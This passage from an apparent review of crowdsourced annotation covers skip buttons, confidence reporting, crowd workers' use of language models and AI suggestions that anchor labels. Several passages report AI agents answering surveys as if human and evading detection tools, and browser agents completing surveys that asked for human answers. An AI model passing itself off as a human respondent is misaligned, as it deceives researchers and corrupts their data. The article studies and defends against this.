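If the six people had to choose and picked at random, the result would average 60%, the same as counting half votes but noisier.

A "both bad" option lets annotators record that neither reply is acceptable, which a preference between the two can't show. The formula for training the reward model uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, so a pair of excellent replies and a pair of dangerous ones can have the same effect on training. If the requester drops the pairs that annotators mark "both bad", the training data loses the prompts on which the AI system does worst. It would be better to keep those prompts and ask someone to write an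 acceptable reply to each.

Another solution is to ask annotators to judge each reply on its own as well as choose the one they prefer. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI agents that can read a person's emails and calendar and might reveal private details in a message. Annotators marked whether each of two possible messages leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, then said which they preferred. They could therefore record that both messages leaked and still say which was better.

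Tamber and colleagues also reviewed every "unsure" annotation by hand and dropped it after confirming it. In the final 3,516 annotations, people agreed on the better message 78% of the time. But the researchers had already filtered out many close calls before annotation, keeping a pair only if three language models all flagged at least one message as leaking and most of the models' comparisons favoured the same message. The 78% therefore describes agreement on relatively clear cases, among people sure enough to answer.

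Dropping the unsure annotations is reasonable if they come from people who didn't understand the scenario. But Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgement partly defines what counts as a privacy violation. If so, widespread uncertainty about a message may show that people have no settled rule for that situation. An agent trained only on the clear cases may be too confident about unclear ones, where it would do better to ask the user before sending anything.

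### How skipping makes a data set too easy

Shah and Zhou note that skipped labels aren't missing at random, because people skip more when a question is hard. This can raise accuracy even if annotators judge no better. Suppose that a requester has 700 easy items, which annotators judge with 95% accuracy, and 300 hard ones, which they judge with 65% accuracy. If annotators answer everything, overall accuracy is 86%. If they skip 5% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, accuracy rises to 89%, because hard items now make up only 18% of the answered items instead of 30%.

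The same thing happens when the requester uses these labels to test an AI system. A system that is right on 98% of the easy items and 70% of the hard ones would score 90% on the full set, but 93% on the items annotators answered. People would trust it slightly too much, and most of its unreported errors would be on the hard items.

Giving more weight to the remaining hard items would correct the balance between the two groups, but it can't make up for the loss of the hardest items, which annotators probably skipped. A better remedy is to record every skip and have an expert label a random sample of the skipped items. Shah and Zhou suggest using skips to decide which questions to pass to an expert or to more workers, which is possible only if the software keeps a record of the skipped items it replaces.

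The requester can also let workers report partial knowledge. In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015), some workers could select every option they thought might be right. Someone who has narrowed a dog's breed down to two can then select both instead of skipping. For a yes-or-no verdict, though, selecting both options gives no more information than skipping.

In that case, asking annotators how sure they are is more useful. Shah and Zhou let a third group of workers choose between "absolutely sure", "moderately sure" and "I don't know". On the bridge photographs, an "absolutely sure" answer to a gold question raised the bonus by 50% if it was right and reduced it to zero if it was wrong. A "moderately sure" answer raised the bonus by 40% if it was right and halved it if it was wrong. Under these terms, workers should have chosen "moderately sure" when they were between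 56% and 83% confident, and "absolutely sure" above that. Across the nine tasks, workers were more often correct when they reported more confidence.

A requester could also have annotators who choose "unsure" give their best guess, so that choosing it saves them no effort. If their guesses on gold questions were right much more often than chance, the requester would know that a skip button had been throwing away useful answers.

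## Do these interventions still work when annotators can use a language model?

Gold questions, explanations and skip buttons all rely on annotators working out the answers they submit. But annotators can now ask a language model for the answer, the explanation or both, and the requester usually sees only the result.

Of these interventions, requiring written explanations is weakened most when annotators can use a language model. A passed check also becomes harder to interpret, because the annotator may not have read the item. Some requesters supply AI help themselves. The timing then matters a lot, because annotators who see a suggestion before judging tend to adopt it.

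### How many crowd workers use one?

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) provides the first estimate, from a task that suits language models well. In June 2023, Mechanical Turk workers earned a dollar for summarising a medical abstract in about 100 words. A classifier trained to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's attributed between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries to a language model, depending on the confidence threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could have been from about 20% to 61%.

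The following month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave a similar job to 720 people on Prolific in a larger study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. Their estimates of language model use depended heavily on how they measured it. Among people who worked without restrictions, the classifier estimated use at 27.6%, but only 15.8% admitted it and 10.9% left plain traces, such as leftovers from ChatGPT's web page in pasted text.

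By 2025, suspected language model use differed greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy that included several open questions. They suspected participants of using a language model if they copied and pasted long passages in ways that suggested it, or if they said they had used one. These participants made up 8% of 50 on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Both groups had approval rates above 98%, roughly what Mandel and colleagues required for Riddle Books, so a high approval rate evidently no longer guarantees much.

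The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect a few organised groups, because 41% of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin also couldn't confirm any individual case of AI use, and some people who said they had used AI may have been clicking at random.

Researchers who run such studies have noticed the problem too. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 of them. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of language models in it. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of that very survey.)

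All these figures are for written answers. None of the studies measured how often people consult a language model before clicking "Yes" or "No". An annotator in a hurry has little reason to do so, because clicking takes a second. Requiring a written explanation gives annotators a reason to open a language model, and they may then ask it for the verdict too.

The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could answer surveys like a person without being detected, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that software completing a whole task by itself is a different problem from a person getting help.

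Annotators don't seem to use language models often yet. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found probable non-human text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The suspicious responses were so poor that the lead author blames old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, which did better than people on nearly every measure when he tested them. Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detection tool.

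### What a passed check no longer shows

Gold questions test whether an answer is right, but not whether the annotator worked it out. Requesters also prefer gold questions with clear answers, which a language model is especially likely to get right. An annotator who forwards every item to a language model could therefore pass more easily than a careful annotator who works alone. This may not matter if the requester only wants correct answers, but someone trying to learn what people prefer could collect a language model's preferences instead, even when annotators score very well on every check.

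Language models can also pass checks of whether annotators are reading. Three commercial models all correctly answered Xu and Malkin's comprehension question. Yet only 67% of the participants suspected of using a language model got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin attribute this to some people letting a language model write their text but clicking through the multiple-choice questions without reading.

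If so, comprehension checks still catch some careless people. But 41 of the 46 suspected language model users came from Mechanical Turk, and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. This is almost a comparison between two platforms, so it is weak evidence of how using a language model affects one person's accuracy.

Speed is no better as a sign of language model use. Suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 28 listed unusually fast work as one of the signs.

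Explanations suffer more, because writing is what language models do best. On one open question, the suspected answers had a median length of 31 words and covered four themes, while other people's answers had 12 words and covered one. Two raters also found the suspected users' responses more polished and more detailed. A requester who kept only the most thorough explanations would be selecting for language models. (Even sincere explanations were imperfect evidence, given how readily people defend a choice they never made.)

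One-sided explanation also becomes a much weaker deterrent. In the simple model of that rule, an annotator who minds the writing half as much as they value being right has to be 75% sure before saying "yes". If a language model takes over four fifths of the effort, 55% is enough. The annotator also no longer has a reason to look at the item again. Mandel and colleagues got 87% precision at a time when workers had to write their own eight words, and a requester can't assume workers do that today.

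Language models undermine quotations slightly less, because a requester can automatically check that the quoted passage is in the item, although a language model can pick passages too. An unsure annotator can now submit a language model's guess instead of using the skip button, and a bonus for correct answers makes that more tempting.

Asking more people doesn't help if they consult the same source. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. But if three of them copy the same language model, which is also right 80% of the time, their shared answer always wins and the majority vote is right only 80% of the time.

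### Do the safeguards work?

Veselovsky and colleagues provide the best test, because they randomly divided their 720 participants into nine groups of about 80. Some groups read a direct request not to use a language model. Some saw the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text, and others couldn't copy or paste at all. Four of the groups show the pattern:

| Safeguard | Use according to the classifier | Use that people admitted | Plain traces of use |
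|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Direct request and image | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Direct request and no copying | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

The request combined with an obstacle cut estimated use by more than 40%. The request alone apparently did more to stop people from admitting use than to stop the use itself, since admissions fell by four fifths while the classifier's estimate barely changed. People who can't paste leave fewer traces, so the last column overstates the effect of blocking pasting.

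Among summaries that the classifier labeled as human, those from people who had read the direct request contained fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. This may be because people who would otherwise have used a language model write worse summaries on their own. Or the classifier may have misclassified some good AI summaries in the other groups as human, which would have made those groups look better than they were.

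Xu and Malkin tested similar measures two years later. When they asked people on Prolific to agree to work without AI, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none. That is encouraging, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, before correcting for the study's many other tests.

Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk. At least 27.5% of participants still seemed to have used a language model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copying enabled and recording it, because a requester who blocks it loses the best sign of AI use without necessarily getting better work.

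A stated ban did have a clear effect on AI agents that control a web browser. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt the survey 90 times in its ordinary form and 90 times with the request for human answers. The agents completed the ordinary survey 38 times and the version with the request seven times. These were small trials of early products, and later agents may behave differently.

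Other recent studies have combined several safeguards. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026), 321 people on Prolific judged how much distress Reddit users were expressing in their posts. The researchers banned AI in the instructions, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of a post. Anyone flagged during the practice round couldn't continue, and the researchers later dropped individual judgements if the annotator had copied the post. The screening stage flagged 38% of the people who started.

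That figure measures how strict the screening was, not how much AI use it prevented. Everyone faced the same safeguards, so there is no comparison group without them. Copying is also weak evidence by itself. Xu and Malkin found that 31% of their participants copied or pasted something at least once, but don't treat a single instance as suspicious. People might copy a phrase to look it up. Aquilina and colleagues probably turned away some honest people, perhaps unusually conscientious ones.

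A test for bots can suggest that a person is present, but that person may still be using a language model. In a pilot described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. In the main study, the researchers added a standard test for bots, and only 0.2% failed it.

Velutharambath and colleagues found that warnings were the most common precaution. Of the 31 researchers who had taken precautions before they found language model use in their data, about two thirds had used warnings and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues consider the effect of warnings hard to assess and suggest that a warning may even give people the idea of using a language model.

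Software for detecting AI-written text is not a complete solution either. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily catch simple uses of AI but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole respondent. Adding behavioural signs improved detection.

### What happens when the requester supplies the suggestions

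Requesters can also offer AI help openly, usually hoping for faster or more consistent labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators from Prolific. In the main experiment, people read quotations from community conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, and chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations, either alone or after seeing a language model's suggested labels.

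| Measure | No suggestions | Suggestions from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quotation | 54 s | 66–79 s |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions didn't make annotators faster. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain the extra time. These annotators felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They followed the suggestions about as often whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

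The last row is the most worrying for anyone who uses human labels to test an AI system. It gives GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, and its score rose by 0.32 only because the people who produced the answer key had seen those labels first.

The suggestions could also have changed what researchers concluded about the conversations. With the suggestions, the majority found 19 quotations in which someone had based a decision on data, compared with four without them.

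Some of the added labels may have been right, since people choosing from 20 labels on their own probably overlook a few, and a suggestion can remind them. No expert had established the correct labels, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the answers better or worse. But the usual checks wouldn't reveal the suggestions' influence. About 12% of answers to the test questions were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups, and agreement between annotators went up, which many requesters would take as a sign of quality.

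Having annotators consult different language models may not make their labels much more independent. Schroeder and colleagues also collected suggestions from Llama, an open model. The two models' labels matched each other better (a score of 0.62) than either matched the labels of people working alone (0.47 and 0.44).

### Help before or after the annotator has judged

In that experiment and in Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures, annotators saw the suggested answer before forming their own. For PrivacyAlign, the collection of judgements about AI agents that might leak private details, Tamber and colleagues showed annotators an AI-written comparison of the two messages only after they had submitted their judgements and a written reason. The annotators could then revise both.

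The help differs in content as well as timing. The PrivacyAlign comparison lists the information in each message and marks what appears in only one of them, without indicating whether sharing it was appropriate. An annotator who had missed a disclosed diagnosis could notice it there but would still have to decide whether it mattered.

Even a neutral list can steer people, though. It highlights differences between the messages, so annotators may pay less attention to a detail that both of them leak. It could also affect judgements about omissions by pointing out what one message includes and the other doesn't. PrivacyAlign's annotators couldn't see the emails and other records behind the messages, and Tamber and colleagues say that they largely judged omissions by comparing the two messages. The effect can't have been overwhelming, because agreement on omissions was only slightly better than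 chance (a kappa of 0.12).

Tamber and colleagues argue that if annotators commit to an answer before seeing the comparison, it can correct oversights without anchoring their original answer. The comparison can't anchor that first answer if the annotator hasn't already consulted a language model, but the revised answer can still drift towards whatever the comparison emphasises. To measure how much this order helps, a requester would have to show a random half of the annotators the comparison before they answer.

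PrivacyAlign also uses a language model to score how specific each explanation is. The researchers manually reviewed annotators whose explanations the model often flagged, and if they confirmed that the work was poor, they removed all of that person's annotations. This should catch people who write "the first one is better" every time. It is much less likely to catch explanations written by another language model, since those tend to be detailed. The manual review mainly protects people who judge well but write briefly.

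*LabelAId* (2024) describes a third design, in which software detects likely mistakes and prompts the worker about them. The prompt appears after the worker has chosen a label, so it can't influence that first choice, and most answers get no prompt. The paper reports a gain in precision of up to 19%.

Part of this gain in precision, like others, could come from annotators withdrawing doubtful labels without thinking harder. Suppose an annotator submits 100 labels, 20 of them wrong, and the software flags 15 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. Deleting every flagged label raises precision from 80% to 93% but also loses ten correct labels. A careful annotator would look again and keep those ten. To find out how much the annotator contributes, a requester could compare the results with those from automatically deleting every flagged label.

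If the software is usually right, annotators may also start to take the absence of a prompt as approval and check their answers less carefully before submitting. The first choice would then no longer be fully independent, even though the AI's help comes after it.

Showing AI suggestions first is hard to justify when the requester wants independent human judgement. The usual argument for it is speed, but Schroeder and colleagues found that it saved no time. Asking for the annotator's own answer first takes some extra time, but lets the requester compare it with the answer given after seeing the suggestion. If the software saves both answers, the requester can use gold questions to check whether suggestions more often lead people to correct a mistake or to abandon a right answer. A few gold questions with deliberately wrong suggestions would show how many people follow them.
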